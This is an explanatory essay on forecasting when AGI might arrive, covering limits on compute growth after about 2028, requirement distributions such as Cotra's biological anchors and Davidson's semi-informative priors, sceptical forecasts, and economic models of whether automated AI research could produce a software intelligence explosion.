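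### Nesov's case for slowing after 2028

Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* compares the systems that trained leading models in 2022 and 2024 with one planned for 2026. Computing power increased about 160-fold over those four years, or 3.55x a year. Compute per dollar improved only 1.4x a year, so most of the growth came from higher spending. At the same pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers barely plausible. By 2030 it would cost $770 billion, which he thinks companies couldn't pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

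Once spending stops rising, compute can grow only as fast as compute per dollar improves. Nesov expects training systems to become about 2,000 times more powerful between 2022 and 2028. If compute per dollar then improves 1.4x a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Commenters on the post accepted that a slowdown was likely but disputed its size. One used chip production to estimate that compute would grow 1.56x a year, with 1.3x from more chips and 1.2x from better ones. At that rate the second 2,000-fold increase takes 17 years instead of about 22. The date of the chip limit depends directly on AI's share of TSMC's advanced capacity, which the same commenter put at only 5% to 10% in 2025, against Todd's estimate of around half in 2026. AI chip production did not grow nearly fast enough to explain the difference, so at least one estimate is wrong or they are based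 on different definitions of capacity.

Costs have turned out higher than Nesov assumed. He expected a system equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s to cost $22–28 billion in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the New Carlisle site has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost around $35 billion. One site is weak evidence, but higher costs would mean reaching his spending limit sooner. But revenue has been growing faster than it was when he wrote. If it keeps growing 3x a year, it will pass $770 billion in 2028, and the condition he attached to his forecast may well be met.

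His doubts about reinforcement learning have held up less well. In 2025 he saw no public evidence that it generalised far beyond competition mathematics and coding, and thought it might only bring out abilities that pretraining had already created. 80,000 Hours reports that AI agents have since broken into real companies' systems and solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. Success at these tasks is still easy to check, so it remains unclear whether reinforcement learning generalises to less clearly defined work.

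### Deliberate slowing and sudden shocks

Developers or governments could also choose to slow down while money and chips are still plentiful. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace frontier AI development. A forecaster should treat such decisions separately from the other limits, because they could come in any year and can be reversed.

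A short pause would delay progress by less than the length of the pause. Suppose every developer stopped training and algorithmic research for six months while chip deliveries continued. If effective compute normally grows 12x a year, they would miss 0.54 orders of magnitude of growth. About 0.30 of that is compute, which they could recover in their next training runs using the chips delivered during the pause. The other 0.24 is algorithmic progress, equal to less than three months of growth in effective compute at the usual rate. A pause by one company would delay the industry even less. A long pause would also slow the growth of compute, because companies would stop ordering chips and suppliers would stop building factories.

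Todd's odds for 80,000 Hours assume no major pause, so the near-term probabilities are too high for anyone who considers one likely. The same goes for a war over Taiwan, which would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories. In February 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030. Developers could keep using the chips they had, but Todd thinks new factories elsewhere would take a couple of years to resume supply.

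### Choosing a date

In the running example, compute grows 4x a year until the end of 2028 and 1.5x a year after that. That date is based mainly on limits on chips and money, which have separate causes but are expected in similar years. The slowdown could reasonably come anytime from 2027 to 2032, and it would probably happen over several years. AI progress would slow later than compute growth. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects that if compute growth slows greatly by 2029, progress will not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to make full use of the compute they already have.

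| Limit | When it may slow growth | Growth that remains | How firmly it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 2027–2030 | Compute 1.4x to 1.7x a year | Spending and cash flow are well documented. Investors' patience is not predictable. |
| Lead times | Gradually, from about 2028 | Spending 1.5x to 1.8x a year | The mechanism is sound, but the extra year per tenfold increase is a rough estimate. |
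| Chip production | 2028–2029, possibly easing after 2031 | Compute about 1.5x a year | AI's share of capacity and ASML's maximum output are both uncertain. |
| Power | 2028–2030 | No good estimate | Site sizes are well documented. Developers have several ways around a shortage. |
| Human-written text | 2026–2029 | Little effect if other data works | The supply is known to within a factor of ten. |
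| Researchers | Early 2030s | No good estimate | A guess based on past hiring. |
| One-time gains | At different times up to about 2030 | Training compute grows no faster than the stock of chips | The arithmetic is firm and the dates are rough. |
| Deliberate slowing or war | Any year | Depends on length and scope | Not predictable from trends. |

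## Turning growth rates into a probability for each year

Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI would take. A forecaster can express this uncertainty as a requirement distribution, which assigns a probability to each amount that might be required. The chance of AGI in a given year is the total probability of the amounts that effective compute grows past in that year.

Let x be how far effective compute has risen above today's largest training run, in orders of magnitude. F(x) is the probability that AGI needs x or less, and f(x) is the probability per order of magnitude at that point. If effective compute gains g orders of magnitude in a year, then

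yearly probability = F(x + g) − F(x) ≈ f(x) × g

This is the chance as seen from today. The hazard rate is the chance that AGI arrives in a year if it has not arrived before, so it divides by the probability that remains:

hazard rate ≈ f(x) × g ÷ (1 − F(x))

Both are proportional to the growth rate g, so halving g halves both. The formula assumes that developers build AGI as soon as they have enough effective compute, which proponents of several of the opposing views dispute.

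### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster puts a 10% probability on AGI arriving within each of the next ten orders of magnitude of effective compute. Suppose also that effective compute grows 12x a year (1.08 orders of magnitude) for four years, then 2.07x a year (0.32 orders of magnitude) because algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth.

| Year | Orders of magnitude gained | Yearly probability | Chance of no AGI before this year | Hazard rate |
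|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.08 | 10.8% | 100% | 10.8% |
| 2028 | 1.08 | 10.8% | 89.2% | 12.1% |
| 2029 | 1.08 | 10.8% | 78.4% | 13.8% |
| 2030 | 1.08 | 10.8% | 67.6% | 16.0% |
| 2031 | 0.32 | 3.2% | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| 2032 | 0.32 | 3.2% | 53.6% | 6.0% |

The forecast puts 43% of the probability in the four years of fast growth. The hazard rate rises during those years even though growth is steady, because each year without AGI rules out some of the lower requirements. It drops by about two-thirds when growth slows, then climbs back to 16% in the early 2040s. The later climb happens only because this forecaster is certain that AGI needs no more than ten orders of magnitude. Allowing for higher requirements, or for AGI being impossible, would make the hazard rate lower and flatter.

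The result depends heavily on how long fast growth lasts. If compute growth slows at the end of 2028, as in the running example, only two years of fast growth remain, and together they account for 22% of the probability. The median date moves from early 2033 to late 2037.

The drop would also be less abrupt than in the table, because algorithmic progress would take several years to slow fully. If algorithms were still improving 1.8x a year one year after compute growth slowed, the yearly probability would then be about 4.3%. If algorithmic progress never slowed, the probability would stay at 6.5%. Uncertainty about the date smooths the forecast further. Someone who thinks growth is equally likely to slow at the end of 2028 or the end of 2030 should give 2029 and 2030 about 7% each, the average of 10.8% and 3.2%.

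### Where the argument fails

The slowdown in this example divides g by about 3.4, so a year after the slowdown is more likely than a fast year if f is more than 3.4 times as high in the later year. This can't happen with the flat distribution above, but it can with a bell curve centred far from today's level. The table compares the flat distribution with three bell curves, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. All four cases have four fast years, and the bell curves exclude requirements that developers have already passed.

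| Requirement distribution | 2027–2030 in total | 2030 | 2031 | Most likely year after 2030 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat over ten orders | 43% | 10.8% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 6 years away |
| Centred 5 orders away | 38% | 13.8% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 7 years away |
| Centred 8 orders away | 11% | 5.4% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 15–16 years away |
| Centred 12 orders away | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 4.3% | 28 years away |

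With the centre 12 orders of magnitude away, the yearly probability still drops in 2031, but it is tiny just before and after the slowdown and peaks in the mid-2050s. With the centre eight orders away, 2030 is the most likely single year, but 89% of the probability comes later. A forecaster can therefore think 2030 is the most likely year for AGI and still expect it not to arrive by then.

So the claim holds only if there is a substantial probability that the requirements are within about four orders of magnitude of today's level. Todd's odds meet this condition. If compute growth slows at the end of 2028, his 40% for the fast scenario and 30% for the medium one each work out to about 16% per order of magnitude.

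### Requirements based on biology

The best-known attempt to derive a requirement distribution is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). It uses the human brain and its evolution as reference points to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Transformative AI is roughly AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, a definition based on its effects rather than the tasks it can do.

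Most of Cotra's probability rests on a formula for training a neural network that does about ten times as much calculation per second as a human brain:

training compute = compute per second × horizon length × number of training examples

The number of examples grows with the number of parameters. The horizon length is roughly how much experience the network needs before a developer can tell whether a change has improved it. It might be a second for predicting the next word and years for learning to run a long project. A horizon of one year instead of one second multiplies the compute requirement by about 30 million, so Cotra's median estimate rises from about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to 10³⁸ for long ones.

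She gave 20% to short horizons, 30% to medium and 15% to long. She gave 5% to a requirement based on the computation a brain does while a person grows up, 10% to one based on the size of the human genome, and 10% to one based on all the computation animals' nervous systems have done during evolution. She left the last 10% for the possibility that AI needs even more computation than that. These weights are her own judgements, and she wrote that others could reasonably choose different ones.

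Cotra also gave almost no probability to requirements below 10²³ FLOP, the compute used to train the game-playing system AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of requirements up to 10²⁷ FLOP. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have built the system already.

Cotra's forecast put the median date in the 2050s. By 2022 she had moved it to 2040, and Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that the original date is no longer plausible. He attributes most of the error to the growth rate. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6x a year, but Epoch AI's later data showed 10.7x. She was close on spending and chip prices but expected algorithms to improve only about 30% a year, while the measured rate was 200%. She had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had researched least.

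An error of that size matters a great deal when the gap to AGI is large. Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and AGI in Cotra's model at about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years to cross at 3.6x a year and 12 years at 10.7x. Cotra's calculation gave less than a 10% chance of AGI by the dates many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Astral Codex Ten cites, had objected that she used single values for uncertain growth rates, which made the range of dates too narrow. The remedy is to run the formula with several growth rates and average the results.

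Her requirement distribution gives a much earlier date when combined with current growth rates. It puts about 35% of its probability on the three comparisons that require the least compute and 35% on those that require the most, so its median falls among the medium horizons, at around 10³⁴ or 10³⁵ FLOP. If the largest training run of mid-2026 used 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP and algorithms have improved 3x a year since 2020, that run is equivalent to about 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The median is four to five orders of magnitude higher. Developers would reach it around 2030 if fast growth lasted that long, or between about 2032 and 2036 if compute growth slowed at the end of 2028.

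This supports Todd's claim only if the comparisons are sound. Alexander thinks AI's progress on METR's tasks has ruled out the shortest horizons, and that the longest are unlikely because people can split most long projects into shorter ones. But METR measures the length of task an AI can do, while Cotra's horizon describes how developers train it, so a model trained with quick feedback might still manage long tasks. Alexander isn't sure whether averaging several doubtful comparisons worked because the method was sound or because of luck.

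### Estimates based on past failures

Someone who distrusts all such comparisons can start from the fact that researchers have tried to build AGI since 1956 without success. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) treats this history as a series of failed trials. It defines AGI as a system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

In the simplest version, each calendar year is one trial with an unknown chance of success. If the chance in the first trial was 1/X, then after n failures the chance in the next is

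1 ÷ (X + n)

Setting X to 2 gives the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for events we know nothing about. After 64 years without AGI, it implies a 1.5% chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance between 2021 and 2036. Davidson rejects this rule because it would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year. He prefers an X of about 300, based on how often ambitious research fields have reached their goals. That reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 to 4%, or about 0.27% a year.

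In this version, the growth of compute and research has no effect. It is a precise form of the view Todd rejects, that AGI is about as likely to arrive in one year as in the next.

Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in an input. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 when the input is the total work researchers have ever done on AI, and 15% when it is the compute of the largest training run. These probabilities are higher because both inputs were growing fast, so each year contains more trials. An input that grows 4x in a year goes through 139 increases of 1%, while one that grows 1.5x goes through 41. Counting trials this way is equivalent to measuring growth on a logarithmic scale, so it leads to the same conclusion as the formula.

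Compute has grown much faster than Davidson assumed. In his conservative case, the largest run of 2036 would cost $100 million, with compute 100 times cheaper than in 2020. That would buy about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 came close to that in 2025. Almost all the trials that this case predicted by 2036 have therefore already failed, and new trials are happening faster than he expected.

Continuing Davidson's calculation from 2026 with one of his middle settings gives a chance of about 1.2% for each year of 4x growth and 0.4% for each year of 1.5x growth. The probability falls by the same proportion as in the worked example, but it starts much lower because the method spreads probability over a huge range of requirements and leaves out what we know about what AI can do. Davidson intended it as a starting point that people would adjust for other evidence. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036,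 with a range of 1% to 18%.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, called the method useless because research has no clear "first trial". Davidson had anticipated this kind of objection. He argues that the trials are only a way to generate a probability distribution over the total effort required, and that this distribution can be reasonable even if research doesn't consist of separate attempts. That is a good reply, but forecasters still have to use judgement to set the first-trial probability, which is the input that matters most.

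### Requirements based on what models can do

Other forecasters set the compute requirement by asking how far current models are from doing some important task. Epoch AI's Direct Approach used the task of writing a scientific paper. The better a language model predicts text, the more of its writing a judge must read to tell it apart from an expert's. Prediction error falls predictably as compute increases, so Epoch AI could estimate how much compute a model would need to pass as an expert for the length of a paper.

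That amount is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because developers might find a way to automate research that takes less compute than imitating researchers' writing. Epoch AI therefore moved its estimates about 29% closer to 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale and reduced the probability of requirements that existing models had already met. It then ran many simulations with different requirements and growth rates and counted how often developers had enough effective compute by each year.

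The published version gives transformative AI a 57% chance by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The probability rises by an average of about 8 percentage points a year from 2023 to 2030, and by 1.4 a year over the following two decades. The simulations show the pattern Todd describes because spending and algorithmic gains both approach limits in them.

The figures are fragile partly because they depend on how much more text human judges need than a perfect judge would. Epoch AI put this at about 53 times as much, based on a poll of its own staff, and called it perhaps the most subjective number in the model. It also warned that the result was not its overall view of when transformative AI would arrive. Epoch AI disabled the interactive version in March 2024 but left the code available. The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, and that year has passed without it. Someone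 who accepted the rest of the distribution would now give about a 52% chance by 2030, because 47 of the remaining 90 percentage points fall before then.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used a simpler comparison. He likened GPT-2's abilities to a preschooler's and GPT-4's to a smart high-school student's. He expected compute and algorithms each to add about half an order of magnitude a year, with further gains from turning chatbots into agents. He expected another jump of the same size by 2027, which he thought made AGI by then "strikingly plausible".

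He titled one section "this decade or bust". He argued that forecasters should spread their probability evenly over orders of magnitude instead of years, and that developers would cover fewer orders of magnitude each year once spending, chip improvements and hiring slowed. This is the flat distribution from the worked example, without numbers. Compute has since grown at least as fast as he expected, but his date can't be tested until the end of 2027, and even then "strikingly plausible" is too vague to score as a forecast.

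Time horizons measure the distance more exactly. Extrapolating the trend since 2024, 80,000 Hours projects that AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% success in 2028, and tasks lasting several years one or two years later. At current growth rates, the first milestone is roughly two orders of magnitude of effective compute away, and the second is three to four. A forecaster who thinks either milestone is close to AGI should give the years of fast growth a high probability. One who thinks METR's tasks are much tidier than real jobs should assume that AGI requires more effective compute.

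Poor performance today is weak evidence that the requirement is far off. 80,000 Hours points out that small gains in reliability can make a large difference on long tasks. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time.

### The case for a much longer wait

80,000 Hours calls Ege Erdil's *The case for multidecade AI timelines*, published by Epoch AI, probably the most influential case against AGI arriving soon. Erdil still expects AI to transform society, but on a timescale of roughly 30 years. The formula gives a median 30 years away if the median requirement is 12 to 13 orders of magnitude above today's level and fast growth lasts four more years, or 11 orders of magnitude if it lasts only two. Erdil and Todd could therefore disagree only about f, even if both expect growth to slow at the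 same time.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) give an even more sceptical forecast in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They estimated the probability of each of ten events, given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities.

| Group of events | Estimates | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms and find a way for AI to learn faster than people | 60%, 40% | 24% |
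| AI costs under $25 an hour to run, good robots become cheap, and chip and power production grows massively | 16%, 60%, 46% | 4.4% |
| Regulation, delay caused by AI itself, war, pandemics and depressions do not derail progress | 70%, 90%, 70%, 90%, 95% | 38% |

The product of the ten probabilities is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying so many probabilities almost guarantees a low result, but they reply that their steps are general enough to cover different routes to AGI and that they raised some estimates to account for success at earlier steps. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than we do today.

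Much of the gap between this forecast and others comes from its definition of AGI. The AI must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and companies must already be using it on a large scale. AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks at any price doesn't require the second group of events, and the forecast's estimates for the remaining events multiply to about 9%. That is still far below the worked example, which reaches about 85% by the end of 2043.

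Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, while Cotra and Davidson used a central estimate of 10¹⁵. In Cotra's formula, a network that does more calculation per second also has more parameters and so needs more training examples. The higher estimate would therefore raise the training requirement by about nine to eleven orders of magnitude. Developers need about eight years to gain nine orders of magnitude at the fast rate and about 28 years at the slow one, so the higher estimate implies that AGI will arrive well after the slowdown.

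Their 40% estimate for faster learning now looks too low, at least for some tasks. They thought faster learning would require new methods for simulation or parallel learning. 80,000 Hours reports that better virtual environments have since become a major source of progress, though mostly on tasks where software can check the answer.

Requiring several steps doesn't by itself make AGI unlikely soon. Davidson tested a version of his model in which researchers have to reach several independent goals. When he held the chance of success within the first century fixed, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose slightly, because some of the probability shifted from the early decades to later ones.

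### If AGI waits for an idea

The formula treats better algorithms as a steady multiplier on compute. It leaves out the possibility that no realistic amount of compute would be enough for AGI without a particular idea, such as a way for models to keep learning on the job.

If every year of one researcher's work has the same small chance of producing the idea, the hazard rate depends on the size of the workforce and not on its growth. If each 1% increase in total past work has the same chance, as in Davidson's version, the hazard rate does depend on growth, but it falls only gradually when growth slows. For example, if the workforce has been growing 1.6x a year and slows to 1.1x, the hazard rate falls by about a quarter in the first year and takes three years to halve.

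AGI might also need both the missing idea and enough effective compute. Todd estimates that fundamental advances come about once a decade, which suggests a roughly 10% chance each year of finding the missing one. Combining this with the flat distribution, and treating the two as independent, gives a 15% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, compared with 43% if the idea isn't needed. The slowdown now lowers the yearly probability by a third instead of 70%, from 6.1% in 2030 to 4.1% in 2031, after which it stays close to 4% for years. The median moves to 2039, so most of the probability now falls after the slowdown begins.

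### If AGI waits for real-world data

80,000 Hours also raises the possibility that AI can't learn many important jobs without years of data from doing them. This data grows as more people use AI. If revenue is a guide, use is growing more than 3x a year, and that rate can't last much longer than the growth of compute. So even if AI needs large amounts of this data, AGI would still be more likely to arrive in the years of fast growth.

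AI may need training data that takes a long time to produce, however many chips the developer has. If it takes a year to find out whether a business decision was right, and an AI has to learn from five such decisions in sequence, the process takes five years. Developers can avoid some of this delay by training in simulations or by using other models to grade the AI's work, but only if the simulation or grader is accurate enough. Todd thinks problems of this kind could push AGI into the late 2030s.

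A forecaster who finds both the basic formula and the missing-idea version plausible can average them. With equal weights, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is about 29%, and the yearly probability falls from 8.4% in 2030 to 3.7% in 2031. The weights should change as time passes. If 2030 ended without AGI, the basic formula's weight would fall from 50% to 40%, because it gave AGI a higher chance of arriving by then.

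## Allowing for AI that does AI research

In the forecasts so far, people do the AI research. The race Todd describes depends partly on whether AI can take over enough of that work before chip supply and hiring slow. A forecast that allows for both outcomes has two branches, with very different yearly probabilities of AGI after about 2029.

How much labour AI would have to supply depends on how much researchers matter compared with compute. The table uses the version of the ideas equation that includes labour. It assumes that algorithms have improved 3x a year while research compute grew 4x and staff 1.6x, and that compute growth then falls to 1.5x a year.

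| Labour's weight in research | Labour growth that keeps algorithms improving 3x a year | Labour growth that keeps effective compute growing 12x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 2.6x a year | 7x a year |
| One-third | 11x a year | about 200x a year |

The number of AI researchers a company can run rises with its chips and the efficiency of its algorithms. With chips growing 1.5x a year and algorithms improving 3x, that number would rise 4.5x a year even if the AI became no better at research. That growth is more than enough to keep algorithms improving 3x a year if labour has two-thirds of the weight, but far too little if it has one-third. The calculation also assumes that AI can do a researcher's whole job.

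### When progress feeds itself

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu add AI to the research workforce like this:

L = H + A × K ÷ c

H is the number of human researchers, K is the compute available for running AI researchers, and c is the compute one AI researcher needs when A is 1. As a simplification, the equation treats savings in training AI and savings in running it as the same.

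Suppose AI researchers come to outnumber people by far while the stock of chips stays fixed. Labour then rises in proportion to A. Leaving research compute out for the moment, the ideas equation becomes

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × A^λ

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Better algorithms now speed up discovery by supplying more AI researchers, but finding them uses up the easier ideas, which slows discovery down. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. Davidson states the same condition by asking how many times software doubles when the total research input doubles. If it doubles more than once, each round of progress produces a larger workforce than the next round needs to keep up the pace.

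The next table works through one case on each side. In both, algorithms initially improve 3x a year, the number of chips stays fixed and λ is 1.

| Doubling of algorithmic efficiency | Time taken if r = 1.5 | Time taken if r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.8 months | 8.5 months |
| Second | 5.4 months | 10.7 months |
| Third | 4.3 months | 13.5 months |
| Fourth | 3.4 months | 17.0 months |
| Fifth | 2.7 months | 21.5 months |
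| All five | 1.9 years | 5.9 years |

If r = 1, every doubling would take 7.6 months. If r = 1.5, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 2.7 years, so it must stop being realistic before then. Training time is one limit, because a single run can already take three months or more, and a company can't put a discovery into a new model faster than it can train one.

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it needs no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They stress that automating all AI research would not be enough to produce one. In the right-hand column of the table, progress slows even though AI does all the research. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

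Estimates of r that leave out compute are mostly above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) also concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Progress in the first months might be faster than the table suggests, because Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands.

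### How a shortage of compute could stop it

Researchers need chips to test ideas, so if the stock of chips is fixed, the outcome depends on how well extra labour can substitute for compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, labour and compute work only in a fixed ratio, like drivers and buses. The higher σ is, the more easily one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu derive different conditions for explosive growth depending on σ.

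| Substitution between labour and compute | Condition for explosive growth with fixed chips |
|---|---|
| Easy (σ above 1) | λ > β |
| Intermediate (σ = 1) | λ × labour's weight > β |
| Poor (σ below 1) | β < 0 |

The last condition almost rules out an explosion, because a negative β means ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. If that were true, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. When substitution is poor and ideas get harder to find, even an unlimited number of AI researchers can speed up research only to a limit, and progress then slows as the easy ideas run out.

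The intermediate case is demanding too. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives compute two-thirds of the weight in research and labour one-third. Its figures for the growth of a leading company's inputs and algorithms imply an r of about 0.95. With chips fixed, only labour's share counts, so the effective return falls to about 0.3, well below 1. Giving labour two-thirds of the weight instead raises it to about 0.7. With the higher estimates that Chan and colleagues cite, the effective return would exceed 1 only at the upper end of their range, and only if labour had the larger weight.

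Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared the compute each company used per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies respond by spending a larger share of their budgets on compute, then compute and researchers are substitutes. Their baseline model gave a σ of 2.58.

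The alternative model replaces compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training run. Those experiments have become more expensive relative to researchers because training runs have grown so fast. Companies kept paying for them anyway, which suggests that researchers can't do without them. The estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

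Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and on poor data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That implies OpenAI's research in 2024 used about $30 million of compute, when the company spent at least $1 billion. An error of the same proportion in every year would not change σ, but one that grew over time could.

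### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, who also devised the estimates based on past failures, had answered the compute objection a few months earlier in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He began by working out how much poor substitution between labour and compute would limit algorithmic progress. If the two matter equally today, each value of σ sets a maximum speed that even unlimited AI labour could not exceed on today's chips.

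| σ | Maximum speed, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2x |
| 0.67 | 4x |
| 0.71 | 6x |
| 0.83 | 32x |
| 0.91 | 1,024x |
| 1 | No limit |

Epoch AI had pointed to a σ of about 0.7 in American manufacturing, which implies a maximum of about 6x. Davidson finds any limit below 10x implausible, because unlimited AI researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failures early and optimise every piece of software, while a washing machine factory has few such opportunities. He adds that the manufacturing studies cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while AI could change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones.

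His best argument is that more efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips, so AI research would increase both of its inputs, researchers and experiments. If A doubles both, total research effort doubles however poorly one replaces the other, and the condition goes back to λ > β. Whitfill accepted this in a later exchange and called it "an update for me". Allowing for this effect also lowers the baseline estimate of σ from 2.58 to roughly 0.9, but a value below 1 then matters much less.

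The reply works only if small experiments remain informative. If researchers must test ideas at close to full scale, and they use better algorithms to train more capable models instead of training equally capable ones with less compute, the number of useful experiments does not rise. Davidson points out that training runs have grown faster than total compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence that the number of such experiments was not a hard limit on progress in the past. It can't show how much progress extra labour alone could produce, because companies were adding researchers and compute at the same time.

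Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defined as effective training compute growing by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. He thought compute would probably not limit its early stages.

A forecaster can estimate whether AI labour could offset a slowdown without settling the argument about explosions. If compute growth fell to 1.5x a year, algorithms would have to improve about 8x a year to keep effective compute growing 12x. That is 1.9 times their present pace, measured in orders of magnitude per year, and below all the maximum speeds in the table. Sustaining that pace for years would be harder, because the problems that remain after each discovery are more difficult.

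### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates progress from today's coding tools to AI far better than any person. Its inputs include training compute, research compute and the number of human researchers at the leading developer. The project assumes that growth in compute and staff will slow, and runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

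The simulation has three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, which could replace a developer's entire coding staff. The project estimates how much effective compute this requires by extrapolating METR's time horizons. In the second stage, AI improves at what the project calls research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third stage, AI does all the research, and progress either accelerates or slows until more compute arrives.

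The project's date depends more on how it extrapolates time horizons than on its assumptions about inputs. If every doubling of the time horizon takes the same amount of effective compute, growth is exponential. In the project's view, growth should eventually be faster than that, because an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, this assumption gives an automated coder in 2029. Exponential growth moves the date to 2034, or to 2030 if time horizons keep doubling every four months. By comparison, lowering the projections for compute and staff, as the project did at the end of 2025, moved the date for a similar milestone by about a year.

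Kokotajlo doubted that the recent speed-up showed faster-than-exponential growth. Scores on other tests had accelerated too, and he thought a temporary boost from reinforcement learning was a more likely cause. His colleague Eli Lifland moved the model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown errors and shortages of data. His 10th percentile was 2027 and his 90th was 2085. According to 80,000 Hours, by October 2026 the project expected an automated coder around 2027–2030.

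The project's previous model, which accompanied the scenario *AI 2027*, shows why the ideas equation matters. It wrongly left out the rising difficulty of research, so if AI doubled researchers' productivity, algorithms in the model would improve twice as fast forever. Correcting this, and assuming that AI helps less before coding is fully automated, moved the forecast about two years later.

Self-sustaining progress is also less likely in the new model. In the median case, if only research taste were improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before. Under the same condition, successive doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. Compute and coding ability also improve in the full model, so AI can still advance quickly even if improvements in research taste alone would not keep progress accelerating. The modeled chance of reaching superintelligence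 within three years of an automated coder was 43%, which Lifland raised to 60% after considering automation of chip production and the wider economy.

### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing only the one that controls faster-than-exponential growth could move the model's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026 he published an alternative, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons.

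Its first equation describes research:

dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is algorithmic efficiency, C is compute, L is human labour and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI does half of all the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. Kwa assumes that the tasks AI does never delay the rest.

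The second equation describes automation:

ln(f ÷ (1 − f)) = v × ln(C × S ÷ E)

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly further progress automates the rest. Automation follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. Raising f, the automated share of tasks, from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute across Kwa's range for v. He describes that range, like most of his other values, as an educated guess.

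He assumes that AI could do 25–50% of research tasks in January 2026 and that algorithms were then improving 5x a year. In his model, compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then about 2x, slowing gradually to 1.25x by 2058. Human labour doubles each year until 2029 and grows 10% a year after that. The median date for 99% automation in his simulations is the second half of 2032, and most simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035.

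These assumptions imply that 99% automation needs between three and ten orders of magnitude more effective compute than developers had at the start of 2026. This range resembles the flat requirement distribution in the worked example, which helps explain why the two methods give similar dates.

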